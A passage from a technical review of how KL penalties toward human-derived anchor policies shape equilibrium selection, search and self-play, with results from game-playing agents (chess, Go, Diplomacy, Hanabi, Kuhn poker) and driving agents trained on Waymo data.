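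The other result covers only two-player zero-sum games. When both players use piKL, their average policies approach an approximate equilibrium of the original game, in which neither player can gain more than λβ by deviating. Here β is ln(1/p), where p is the lowest probability the anchor policy τ gives to any action. If the players have different values of λ or β, the limit is the larger of their two products. With λ = 0.1 and a lowest probability of 5%, a player could gain at most 0.30 points. If the lowest probability is 0.01%, the limit rises to 0.92.

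Bakhtin and colleagues strengthen the analysis for DiL-piKL, in which each value of λ represents a type of player, from those who closely follow human habits to those who mostly pursue reward. They prove that in any game, the average regret of every type shrinks roughly in proportion to ln(T)/(λT), without the earlier restriction on the algorithm's step size. But low regret is not evidence of a human convention. Two players who have settled on the Right equilibrium also have no regret, because each is already doing the best it can given what the other does.

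In two-player zero-sum games, the players' latest policies, and not just their averages, also provably converge to a single equilibrium of the regularized game. In this equilibrium, each type plays its best policy given the mix of types it may face. The proof relies on the curvature that the penalty adds to each player's reward.

### Why zero-sum results don't carry over

Suppose one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. If the first moves toward Left, the second moves toward Right, which gives the first a reason to turn back. Because these responses counteract each other, a penalty of any size leaves a single equilibrium. When both players want to match, a move toward Left by one gives the other more reason to go Left, which encourages the first to go further. The penalty can rule out a second equilibrium only if it is strong enough to overcome this feedback.

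The equilibria are also arranged differently. In a two-player zero-sum game, they are interchangeable and form a connected set, so an algorithm can move along the set toward the equilibrium closest to the anchor without either player losing by it. In the matching game, the equilibrium where both players go Left is separate from the one where both go Right. Most of the policies between them are not equilibria, and players who move gradually from one to the other fail to match more and more often until they pass the middle.

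*Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) shows how well the penalty can select an equilibrium in zero-sum games, using six small games whose equilibria are all known and 180 randomly generated ones. One of the training rules tested was Regularized Nash Dynamics, which the Stratego program DeepNash uses. It penalizes departures from a reference policy and periodically resets that reference to the current policy. Starting from a uniform reference, it found the most random equilibrium, which is the one closest to that reference, in all 162 randomly generated games where both it and a rival method converged. Leal presents these data as support for a general conjecture that training selects the equilibrium closest to the reference.

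Resetting the reference has much the same effect as lowering λ. If Q stayed fixed, K resets with the same λ would give a policy proportional to τ(a) exp(KQ(a)/λ), the same policy as a single round with λ/K. But in Leal's experiments, lowering λ with the reference fixed worked less well. Once the penalty became too weak, the players began to cycle in response to each other, and their policies became easier to exploit.

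Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, then used the reference to try to steer training toward a particular equilibrium. One test game was Kuhn poker, a version of poker with three cards. In its equilibria, the first player bluffs with the lowest card between zero and a third of the time. Leal set the starting reference to an equilibrium with the desired bluffing rate and trained as usual, with periodic resets.

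Across five games, the resulting probability differed from the requested one by 0.007 on average. The reference, not the policy's starting point, determined which equilibrium training reached. Training that began at a bluffing rate of 0.05 with a reference of 0.30 ended at 0.300, and training with the two values swapped ended at 0.050.

Steering failed in several situations:

- In one game, requests near the edge of the possible range fell well short. A request for 0.32 ended near 0.186, which was a genuine equilibrium but the wrong one.
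- With the default step size, training failed to converge in some games. In another, it reached near-equilibria scattered across the range, so a single run could look successful by luck.
- A fixed reference that was not itself an equilibrium steered the agent, but left policies that best-responding opponents could exploit for a combined 0.08 to 0.25 points.

The last failure matters most for human data because a clone of human play is almost never an exact equilibrium. A rough reference that leaned toward safe actions also steered unpredictably, even with resets, producing a bluffing rate of 0.115 when the closest-equilibrium rule predicted 0.029.

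The equilibria of these games are interchangeable, so a wrong choice matters only against opponents who make mistakes. In a coordination game, though, a wrong choice can leave the players with no reward.

### Regularized equilibria in coordination games

When players share a reward, training can be treated as hill climbing. In the matching game, the height of the hill is the shared score minus both players' penalties. When one player changes policy and the other does not, the height changes by exactly as much as that player's own penalized reward. Game theorists call such a function a *potential*, and its peaks are regularized equilibria. At λ = 0.1, the Left peak has a height of 0.90 and the Right peak 0.82. A method that searched all pairs of policies would choose Left, but players who improve in small steps can stop at Right.

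If the potential is strictly concave (it curves downward in every direction), it has only one peak, so the players cannot stop at the wrong one. Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2026), in *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*, use this property to select one equilibrium in games that combine a shared benefit with individual costs. They prove that the selected policies are also an approximate equilibrium of the original game, with an error that depends on the regularizer. Their learning method maximizes a series of easier functions, one after another, in place of the potential.

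The matching game meets their condition only when λ is above 0.5. For each player, the penalty curves the potential downward by at least 4λ, while the reward for matching can curve it upward by 2. Wang's general theorem gives the same threshold for any anchor in this game. That threshold is exact for a 50/50 anchor but higher than necessary for a 60/40 anchor, where the equilibrium stays unique until λ falls to about 0.335. With the 60/40 anchor and λ = 0.5, players who randomize match only 77% of the time, so requiring a concave potential would lead to frequent mismatches.

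Vojnović's results show that the number of equilibria depends heavily on whether agents compete or cooperate. In one version of the model, each agent keeps a fixed reference and judges its answers by how often they would be preferred to other agents' answers. This version has a single equilibrium if every agent's temperature is above 0.5. If the agents share the same preferences and the attention they give one another satisfies a balance condition, this holds at every temperature. This fits the zero-sum pattern, because in each comparison one answer's gain is the other's loss.

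*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies regularized equilibria to teams of language models. Xie, Zhou and colleagues argue that such teams are often unstable because their members mix conventions. For instance, one model may divide up the work while another expects a debate. Their method gives each model a bonus for randomness, which is equivalent to a penalty for moving away from a uniform anchor. They prove that the equilibrium is unique if the smallest temperature exceeds a measure of how strongly the models' choices affect one another. On reasoning and planning tasks, the method beat comparable baselines by 4.3 percentage points when it only adjusted prompts and by 8.5 when it fine-tuned the models.

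Their paper calls a game fully cooperative when this measure is zero, but that can't be right in general. The matching game is fully cooperative, and it has several equilibria because each player's choice affects the other so strongly. Xie and colleagues treat the condition mainly as a design principle, since it can require more randomness than large models need.

A unique equilibrium may also not be useful. In the matching game with a uniform anchor, the only equilibrium above λ = 0.5 is for both players to flip a coin, so they match half the time. Xie and colleagues prove that as the temperatures fall to zero, any policies the models approach form an equilibrium of the original game, but the theorem doesn't determine which one. Any good convention may be enough for a team of machines, but an agent that has to work with people needs an anchor that favors their convention.

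## Search that stays close to human play

A clone picks moves without looking ahead. piKL, which Jacob and colleagues introduced in 2021, searches for a good action before each move, while the KL penalty keeps the result near the clone's choices. The clone needs no retraining, and a new value of λ takes effect on the next move. Jacob and colleagues tested piKL in chess, Go, Diplomacy and Hanabi, using three kinds of search to suit the games' different rules.

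### Tree search in chess and Go

In Monte Carlo tree search, the program explores one line of play at a time, starting from the current position. At every position along the line, it picks the move with the largest

Q(a) + c τ(a) √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average result of the lines that have tried move a so far, n(a) is the number of those lines, and N is the total for all moves. τ(a) is the probability that a neural network gives move a, and c is the exploration constant. When a line reaches a new position, the same network estimates who will win from there, and the program updates the averages along the line. After a fixed number of lines, the program either picks a move with probability proportional to how often it tried that move, or takes the move it tried most.

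AlphaZero, a program for chess and Go, uses this rule with a τ it learned by playing against itself. Jacob and colleagues instead used networks trained on human games to provide both τ and the estimates of who will win.

The second term is a bonus for moves that people like, and it shrinks each time the program tries the move. Because the program always picks the largest total, the totals end up roughly equal. Let π(a) = n(a)/N be the share of lines that tried move a. If we ignore the 1 in the denominator, the search settles where

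Q(a) + (c/√N) τ(a)/π(a)

is the same for every move. This is the condition for the best policy under the reverse penalty D(τ ‖ π), with λ = c/√N. So c acts as the penalty weight. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked this out with λ = c√N/(A + N), where A is the number of legal moves. The penalty gets weaker as the search gets longer. (The main text of the piKL paper makes λ proportional to c√N, which reverses the effect of N, but an appendix has it right.)

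Suppose the clone gives one move 60% and another 40%, and the search values them at 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. After 49 lines with c = 10, λ is about 1.43 and the formula gives the better move 45% of the visits, so the clone's favorite still gets more. With c = 2 the better move gets 64%, and with c = 0.5 it gets 87%.

For chess, Jacob and colleagues used three of the Maia clones. For Go, they trained a clone on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016. The search explored only 50 lines per move, far fewer than chess engines do. The table shows how often the move the search tried most matched the person's move, and how often the agent with search beat the clone without it when both sampled their moves. Draws count as half a win.

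| c | Approximate λ | Accuracy on 1900-rated chess players | Wins against the chess clone | Accuracy on Go professionals | Wins against the Go clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw clone | ∞ | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 1.43 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
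| 0.5 | 0.07 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

With c = 1, the agent wins over 90% of its games against the clone and still predicts people's moves more accurately than the clone does. Its accuracy falls below the clone's only at c = 0.5. The gains in accuracy are small, about one point in chess and less in Go, but the standard errors are around 0.1. The agent's move probabilities also improved, not just its top prediction. In chess, the average cross-entropy loss on 1900-rated players fell from 1.440 to 1.418 at c = 2, so the agent gave the moves people played about 2% more probability on a typical turn.

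The Maia researchers had earlier found that adding search made predictions worse. They had used a standard engine's settings, which presumably let the search move too far from the clone.

Jacob and colleagues think search helps because stronger players plan more, and several of their results fit this explanation. The best search setting improved accuracy by 0.2 points for players rated 1100, 0.5 for those rated 1500 and 1.1 for those rated 1900. The improvement was larger still when they used a clone to predict players above its own rating band. Search also helped more in slower games, adding 0.8 points for 1900-rated players when each side had three minutes for the whole game and 1.7 when each had ten.

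The win rates come from games against the clone, so they don't measure how well the agent would do against people. The experiments show that a searching agent can be both stronger and more human-like, but not that it can cooperate with people, because both games are zero-sum.

### piKL-hedge for simultaneous moves

Ordinary tree search does not work in Diplomacy, where seven players give their orders at once and the value of an order depends on what the others are about to do. Jacob and colleagues therefore built piKL-hedge on an older algorithm called Hedge, which plays the same situation many times in simulation and shifts probability toward whatever has done well. On each turn, the agent goes through these steps:

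1. For each player, it samples up to 30 of the likeliest actions from the clone. One action is a full set of orders for all of that player's units.
2. Every player samples one action from their current simulated policy.
3. For each player, the program works out what every candidate action would have earned against the actions the others sampled. A value network trained on human games supplies these numbers, and the program adds them to a running total V(a).
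4. It updates each player's policy with the formula below and goes back to step 2.
5. After 512 rounds, it averages each player's policies over all the rounds. The agent plays from its own average.

In round t, the policy is proportional to

exp[(η V(a) + tλη ln τ(a)) / (1 + tλη)],

where V(a) is the total from the earlier rounds and η is a step size. After many rounds the 1 hardly matters, and the expression approaches τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the average value of the action. That is the solution for a single decision, except that Q now depends on six other players who are adjusting too.

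In an invented example, Austria can either support a Russian attack, which the clone does 80% of the time, or launch its own, which the clone does 20% of the time. Let λ be 0.1 and η be 10, so λη = 1.

In round 1 the totals are zero, so the formula makes each probability proportional to the square root of τ, and Austria supports with probability 67%. Suppose Russia's sampled orders include the attack, so that support would earn 0.30 and Austria's own attack 0.20. In round 2, the log odds of support are (10 × 0.10 + 2 ln 4)/3, or 1.26, and the probability of support rises to 78%.

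If Russia's next sampled action is to hold, support earns 0.10 and the attack earns 0.40, which brings their totals to 0.40 and 0.60. In round 3 the log odds of support are (10 × (−0.20) + 3 ln 4)/4, or 0.54, so its probability drops to 63%. Its average probability over the three rounds is 69%.

If the average values stayed at 0.20 and 0.30, Austria would end up supporting about 60% of the time, even though attacking earns more. With λ = 0.001, it would almost always attack.

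### Results in Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues measured accuracy on single-unit orders in 226 human games. They measured strength both by playing the agent against six copies of the clone and by filling all seven seats at random from a pool of eight programs. The pool contained five programs from earlier work, the clone, piKL-hedge, and RMBot, which searches with a different algorithm and no penalty. Each value of λ had its own pool.

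| λ | Score among six clones | Score in the mixed pool | RMBot's score in the same pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% | 36.8% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% | 31.7% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| 0 | 46.5% | 31.7% | 32.2% |

At λ = 0.1, the agent predicts people's orders about as accurately as the clone. It scores 21.1% where another copy of the clone would score 14.3%, which the paper reports as a 1.4-fold improvement. Its result in the mixed pool shows that this is still weak play. At λ = 0.001, the agent is less human-like, but the paper reports that it beats search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. DORA, the agent trained by self-play alone, matched only 29.1% of people's orders.

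The higher score is surprising because the penalty restricts what the agent can do. A likely reason is that the penalty also applies to the six simulated opponents. Without it, the search models them as playing an equilibrium that real opponents may not know. The penalty keeps their simulated play closer to human habits, which helps the agent predict the moves it is trying to support.

The six-clone test favors this approach, though, because the opponents use the same policy that the search uses as its anchor. The mixed pool is a fairer test. There, the approach leads RMBot by 1.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7 on each score, so I consider the lead suggestive at most.

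 The agents that Bakhtin and colleagues later built on piKL did play against people.

### Hanabi

For Hanabi, Jacob and colleagues added the penalty to SPARTA, a search method for cooperative games. A neural network predicts which cards the player may be holding. For each legal action, the program samples likely hands, takes the action, and simulates the rest of the game with the clone playing both seats. It runs 10,000 of these simulations per turn, split among the legal actions. Q(a) is the average final score after action a, and the agent picks actions in proportion to τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

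The table gives scores for pairs in which both players search. The values of λ are far larger here than in the other games because scores can reach 25.

| λ | Accuracy in predicting people | Score when sampling actions | Score when taking the likeliest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.30% | 20.23 | 19.98 |
| 0.5 | 56.04% | 23.11 | 23.72 |
| 1 | 60.22% | 22.60 | 23.39 |
| 2 | 62.44% | 21.63 | 22.93 |
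| 5 | 63.50% | 18.65 | 22.36 |
| 10 | 63.68% | 15.23 | 21.98 |
| 20 | 63.71% | not reported | not reported |
| 50 | 63.68% | not reported | not reported |
| Raw clone | 63.63% | 8.81 | 19.72 |

At λ = 10, the agent predicts human play as well as the clone does and scores over six points more when both sample their actions. Its slightly higher accuracy at λ = 10 and above is within the margin of error. At λ = 2, the agent is about one point less accurate than the clone but scores almost 13 points more than the sampling clone.

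These scores come from self-play, so they don't show how well the agent would play with a person. Jacob and colleagues also ran games in which only one player searched and the other was the plain clone, standing in for a human. At λ = 10, these pairs scored 11.04 when sampling and 21.45 when taking the most likely action, so most of the gain in the sampling games required both players to search. Even this test favors the searching player, because its search correctly assumes that its partner is the clone. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) later used piKL in training a partner for people.

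### Why a penalty can help with both score and accuracy

Jacob and colleagues examined the Hanabi games and found that the searching agent avoided many of the clone's blunders but kept its humanlike way of giving hints. The formula explains this because large differences in value affect its output strongly, while small ones hardly affect it.

Suppose the clone gives a 5% chance to a play that would lose the team's last life and 15 points. Search lowers that chance to about 1% at λ = 10 and about 0.003% at λ = 2. Suppose the clone also uses two hints 60% and 40% of the time, and the rarer one seems to be worth 0.2 points more. At λ = 2, the split becomes 58% to 42%. Search at this setting nearly eliminates the blunder but changes the human preference between hints only slightly.

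A difference of 0.2 points may be sampling noise. With 20 legal actions, the search simulates 500 games for each. If final scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, each average has a standard error of about 0.22. An agent with no penalty therefore picks between near-equal hints largely by chance, which helps explain why its accuracy is only 25%. With the penalty, the agent chooses between such hints as people do.

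Each searching player assumes that its partner acts like the clone, and the penalty also keeps this assumption roughly true. With no penalty, both partners drift away from the clone, and two searchers who take their most likely actions score 19.98, less than the 22.78 of one searcher with a clone. At λ = 0.5, two searchers do better, scoring 23.72 compared with 23.07 for one searcher with a clone.

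Search can be more accurate than the clone only if it makes corrections that people also make. It clearly did so in chess and Go, where strong players calculate and the clone does not, but not in Diplomacy, and the paper doesn't establish why. One possible reason is that the search looks only one turn ahead, while people may be planning an alliance over several years of the game. Another is that the best order depends on guesses about six other players, so small errors in those guesses can lead the search to choose an order nobody would give.

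The range of λ tested may also matter. In chess and Go, where rewards run from −1 to 1, accuracy peaked at a λ of around 0.3. In Diplomacy, where scores run from 0 to 1, Jacob and colleagues tested no values between 0.1 and the raw clone, so they could have missed a small gain at a stronger penalty. Weak players in the data are a less likely explanation, because the agent with λ = 0.1 only matched the clone at every skill level.

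### Human-like chess engines since piKL

Researchers have since tested the idea with newer chess programs, on people and on much better clones. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) present Allie, a network trained on 91 million online blitz games. It predicts the next move, the likely result, and how long a person would think. Its tree search uses only these predictions, all learned from human games, and explores a number of lines proportional to the predicted thinking time.

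In an online test, 2,412 people played 7,483 games against Allie, its variants and the original Maia models. With this adaptive search, Allie's strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 Elo points across ratings from 1000 to 2600. That gap gives the stronger player an expected score of about 57%. The version without search was much worse at matching the strongest players. The piKL chess experiments lacked a test against people like this one. However, the test measures whether the games were even, and an evenly matched opponent may not play like a person.

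Search did little for Allie's predictions. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a shared test set Allie scored 55.9% with search and 55.7% without, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia models, so nearly all of the improvement over Maia came from a better network. The paper's own imitation model, Maia-3, reaches 57.1% without search and with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. It reads the last seven positions as well as the current one, so a player's earlier moves may reveal some of what looks like planning.

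For Go, KataGo's *Extra Networks* page offers a similar tool, a network from July 2024 that predicts human moves across ranks and historical periods. Users can combine it with the engine's search to get more human-like play.

These accuracy figures measure only how often the model's most likely move matched the person's. When an agent samples its moves, its play also depends on the probabilities of its other moves, as the Hanabi clone's 8.81 points show. *UniMaia* (2026), which steers chess policies with language, therefore also uses the probability a model gives to the person's move. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) warns that move accuracy is a limited measure for agents meant to imitate a particular player's style.

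Search still seems to help model the very best players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) keeps Maia-3 fixed and takes its 16 most likely moves. The engine Stockfish scores each move, and a small network trained on human games uses the scores to adjust the moves' probabilities. Under the penalty D(π ‖ τ), piKL adds Q(a)/λ to ln τ(a). Matilda instead adds an amount learned from how people respond to differences in score, so nobody has to choose λ.

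In blitz games by players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. To test whether the engine scores caused this gain, Carlson trained two smaller versions on the same data, one with the scores and one without. The scores cut the prediction loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000. They helped most where Maia-3's first choice was a tactical mistake that the player had avoided.

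Below 2800, Matilda barely improved on Maia-3 in blitz. But Carlson did not compute engine scores for those games, so this isn't evidence that search is useless there. The top group has only 105 players, and finding them meant removing bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules, which made up at least 76% of the raw data above 3000. A clone trained on that data without a filter would have learned to imitate engines.

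Carlson's Go experiment included search for weaker players. Search evidence made almost no difference in predicting strong amateurs' moves, but it reduced the loss by 1.8% for professionals in 2014–15 and 2.2% for those in 2025. The 2014–15 professionals played before strong Go programs existed, so they had not learned these moves from a machine.

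## Small amounts of human data in self-play: from traffic games to driving

Search that stays near a clone needs a fairly good clone, which takes a large collection of human games. Self-play can work with much less human data, because the agent learns the skill from the reward and needs the data mainly to learn which convention to follow. A handful of observations can be enough for that.

### Adding observations to the reward

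Lerer and Peysakhovich call their method *observationally augmented self-play*. They assume that the group the agent will join already follows some equilibrium. The agent can practice in a simulator, and it has a few observations of the group, each consisting of a situation and the action someone took in it. In a very simple game, a program could list every equilibrium and pick the one that makes the observed actions most probable. In larger games this takes too long, so they add the observations to training instead. Each agent maximizes

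J(π) + λ Σ ln π(a | s), summed over the observed pairs of situation s and action a,

where J is the agent's expected reward. (The formula in the paper adds the sum to the negative of the reward, so one of the two terms has the wrong sign.)

In a situation that appears in the data, the sum pulls the agent toward the observed action frequencies, just as the reverse KL penalty D(τ ‖ π) would if τ were those frequencies. But the method needs no clone, and the pull acts only in the recorded situations. Elsewhere, the agent relies on the reward and on whatever its network generalizes from the observations.

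### Why a few observations can be enough

To explain why this might work, Lerer and Peysakhovich analyze a simpler learning process in which two players take turns switching to a best response to each other's current policy. The data affect only the starting policy, which takes the observed action in every situation they cover and is random elsewhere.

In an invented example, a road has nine stretches, and changing sides partway is penalized so heavily that a driver's best response is to stay on whichever side the partner uses on more stretches. If the starting policy picks a side at random on each stretch, the players end up on the right half the time. The chance of ending up on the right rises to 77% if the agent has seen people keep right on two of the stretches, and to 97% if it has seen them do so on four.

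Under the theorem, adding observations never removes a starting policy from the observed convention's basin of attraction. In at least one situation, observing the group's action makes the basin strictly larger.

This holds under a condition called *strategic complements*, which means that if one player changes policy only by adopting the convention's action in more situations, the partner's best response either stays the same or changes only in that way too. The theorem also assumes that the players' policies always converge.

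The proof has two steps. The first covers starting policies that already lead to the convention. Adding observations brings such a policy closer to the convention, and by the condition, every later best response is at least as close as it would have been without them. Since the original sequence reaches the convention, the new one does too. The second step covers starting policies that lead elsewhere. If we replace such a policy's actions with the convention's actions one situation at a time, we end with the convention itself, so one of the replacements must move the policy into the basin, the set of starting policies that lead to the convention. An observation of that situation has the same effect.

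The agents use the data only at the start because forcing them to follow it throughout can create new equilibria. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent who makes the same choice. If one must always choose A, the other four can settle on B, where each earns 3 points and would earn only 1 by switching. The forced agent earns nothing, though it would earn 4 points if it could switch to B.

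A constant λ has a milder version of this effect. If the data pull one agent toward A and the other four choose B, that agent maximizes 4(1 − p) + λ ln p, where p is its probability of choosing A. The maximum is at p = λ/4, so at λ = 1 the agent still chooses A a quarter of the time. Lowering λ toward zero during training removes the problem. Lerer and Peysakhovich kept λ at 1 in their experiments, and the agents still learned policies that fit their partners.

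### Traffic, language and a stag hunt

In the traffic game, ten agents drive around a grid and see only what is nearby. An agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal, and loses 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Across 20 runs of ordinary self-play, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. The researchers then placed a new agent among nine agents from a finished run. With 20 observations, two from each driver, an agent trained by augmented self-play learned to drive on the group's side of the road and scored nearly as well as agents that had trained together, while an agent trained only to imitate the same observations drove badly.

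The second game has many more possible conventions. A speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go to that landmark. Using a different symbol for each landmark allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 codes. Cloning works well for the speaker, who only has to learn three symbols. The listener also has to learn how to move. Cloned listeners failed badly with fewer than 1,024 observations, but augmented self-play produced good listeners from far fewer.

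In the Stag Hunt, two agents move around an 8-by-8 grid for 100 rounds. An agent gets 1 point for stepping on a plant, and both get 5 if they step on the stag together. An agent that reaches the stag alone gets nothing, so hunting earns little early in training, before the partner has learned to hunt. Ordinary self-play never found joint hunting, so the researchers had to use different rewards to train partners that hunt. With a moderate number of observations of these hunters, augmented self-play often learned to hunt too, matching its partner's convention, and it outscored pairs trained together by ordinary self-play.

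The partners in all three games were trained agents, which probably follow their conventions more consistently than people do. Inconsistent observations would make it harder to tell which convention a group uses.

### Learning from actions without their causes

Each observation above pairs an action with the situation that prompted it. On a real road, an onlooker can see that cars keep left without knowing what each driver saw. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, therefore add a third term to the training loss:

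L = L(self-play) + λ₀ L(paired data) + λ₁ L(unpaired data).

The third term comes from a second network, the adversary, which learns to distinguish the agent's actions from recorded ones. The agent's loss is lower when the adversary misclassifies its actions as recorded, so the agent learns to use each action about as often as the group does.

This can rule out most policies. With S equally likely situations and A possible actions, there are A^S deterministic policies. If the group uses action i in a known share pᵢ of the situations, the number that remain is

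S! / ((p₁S)! (p₂S)! … (p_A S)!).

For ten situations and two actions, there are 1,024 policies. Knowing that the group uses each action half the time leaves 252, and knowing that it uses one action nine times in ten leaves 10. In the language game, seeing which three symbols a group uses would cut the 6,840 codes to 6. Two paired examples would then identify the code.

In tests on three tasks, including one where a speaker guides a listener, the method matched the target convention more closely than earlier techniques, with as few as two paired examples. But it needs a representative set of unpaired actions. If the set contains a single action, the adversary pushes the agent to always take that action. The adversary also can't distinguish two codes that use the same symbols equally often, so some paired data remain necessary.

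### Human-regularized PPO

*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) applies the idea to real traffic scenes. Its simulator reconstructs nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of traffic recordings made by self-driving test cars. Each simulated car starts where a recorded car started and earns 1 point if it gets within two meters of where that car ended up. It disappears if it crashes or leaves the road. It earns nothing for driving smoothly or keeping a safe distance. Since every other car is a copy of the agent, self-play may also teach it to pass much closer than people find comfortable.

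They cloned the test car's driving in 200 scenes, 30 minutes in total. Then they trained agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Their version, human-regularized PPO or HR-PPO, minimizes

(1 − λ) L(PPO) + λ D(τ ‖ π), with λ = 0.06.

Unlike the sum in augmented self-play, this penalty applies in every situation the agents reach, including ones that nobody recorded.

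To test compatibility with people, the researchers let the agent control one car while the others, as proxies for human drivers, repeated their recorded movements. The table gives results for 10,000 scenes that the agents had not trained on.

| Agent | Reached goal with replayed drivers | Left the road | Collided | Collided with its own copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% | 14.1% |
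| PPO, self-play | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% | 8.9% |
| HR-PPO, self-play | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% | 6.4% |
| HR-PPO, trained with replayed drivers | 72.7% | 11.9% | 11.4% | 10.3% |

PPO's collision rate triples when its partners change from copies to recorded people. HR-PPO's rate roughly doubles, to about that of the clone, but it reaches its goal far more often than the clone does. (The 93% success rate in the paper's abstract is for HR-PPO agents driving with their own copies in the 200 training scenes.)

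These averages understate the difference because more than 70% of the recorded cars never cross another car's path. In the training scenes, PPO collided in 40% to 65% of cases where its path crossed at least one other. HR-PPO's collision rate stayed within about 8 percentage points of its self-play rate, regardless of how many paths crossed. After watching 50 scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky concluded that HR-PPO kept more distance and drove more like the recorded drivers, which made it better at anticipating them.

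Agents trained directly with replayed drivers collided with them less often than self-play agents did, but reached fewer goals and left the road more often.

### A large model as the anchor

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the crude anchor cloned from 30 minutes of driving with a model trained on about 500,000 Waymo scenes. The model divides driving into 200 short movements, called tokens, and predicts each road user's next token from the map and everyone's past movements. It receives the whole scene, while the agent it guides observes only its own surroundings. The agent has about 65,000 parameters, a fiftieth as many as the model.

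SPACeR gives the agent two signals from the model, a reward of ln τ(a) for each action it takes and a penalty of D(π ‖ τ). These overlap, because the penalty equals

D(π ‖ τ) = −Σ π(a) ln τ(a) − H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of the agent's policy, a measure of how random it is. The penalty therefore already rewards actions that the model considers likely, while also rewarding variety. The likelihood reward alone would push the agent toward the single likeliest action. This fits the experiments, in which the likelihood reward by itself reduced variety and did not improve realism. The penalty did most of the work, and once it was in place, the agents no longer needed a reward for reaching a goal.

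Chang and colleagues measured realism with the scoring method of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. The method simulates each scene 32 times and uses the simulations to estimate how probable the recorded speeds, accelerations, distances and other features are. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.

| Method | Realism of simulated cars |
|---|---|
| PPO, self-play | 0.710 |
| HR-PPO | 0.716 |
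| SPACeR | 0.741 |
| SMART, imitation only | 0.720 |
| CAT-K, imitation with extra training in simulation | 0.766 |

HR-PPO barely improved on plain self-play here, even though its clone had learned from the full dataset, so more data alone did not make the clone a useful anchor. The researchers had to keep HR-PPO's penalty weight at 0.01 because larger values made training unstable, whereas the large model worked with a weight of 1. When they used HR-PPO's original set of actions, they also had to set a minimum for the clone's probabilities, a sign of the overconfidence that clones can show in situations unlike their data.

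Improving the reference model made little difference beyond a certain point. SPACeR agents reached a realism score of 0.732 with a reference model that was a tenth of the size and scored only 0.636 itself. The agents practice with one another and are penalized for crashing, so they can correct many of the model's mistakes.

Chang and colleagues illustrate flaws in the realism score. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a parking lot, and the agent got a low score for continuing along the road, although that was also legal and safe. In others, sensor noise made recorded cars appear to collide, so agents that avoided a collision scored worse. A high score means that the agent resembles the recordings, which is not quite the same as driving well with people.

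Chang and colleagues also used SPACeR agents as traffic to test 38 other driving programs. The programs' scores in SPACeR traffic correlated less with their scores among replayed drivers than their scores in CAT-K traffic did. The team takes this as evidence that SPACeR agents react more than CAT-K agents. This evidence is weak because unrealistic traffic could also lower the correlation.

### Thirty minutes of driving and 63 years of practice

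Unlike these studies, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, June 2026) systematically varied the amount of human driving. Using a method they call spiced self-play, the researchers made clones from 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving by people in Waymo's test cars, and used each clone as the anchor for a new agent.

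The reward is again simple: 1 point for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The penalty is D(τ ‖ π) with λ = 0.075, about as strong as in HR-PPO. The biggest change is the amount of practice. HR-PPO agents took five days to train on 140 million simulated steps. The new agents trained on 20 billion steps, equivalent to 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Agents controlled every road user during this training, so they could not pick up human habits from recorded traffic.

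They then tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes with replayed drivers. A collision counts as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving toward it. A trip is safe if the agent reaches the goal without being in any collision or leaving the road.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Safe trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
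| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days, imitation only | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

With 30 minutes of human data, at-fault collisions fall by two thirds. More data makes no clear difference to collision rates, given the paper's margins of 0.2 to 0.3 points. A clone trained on the 30 minutes of data completes only 37% of trips safely by itself, so the agent learns most of its skill from self-play.

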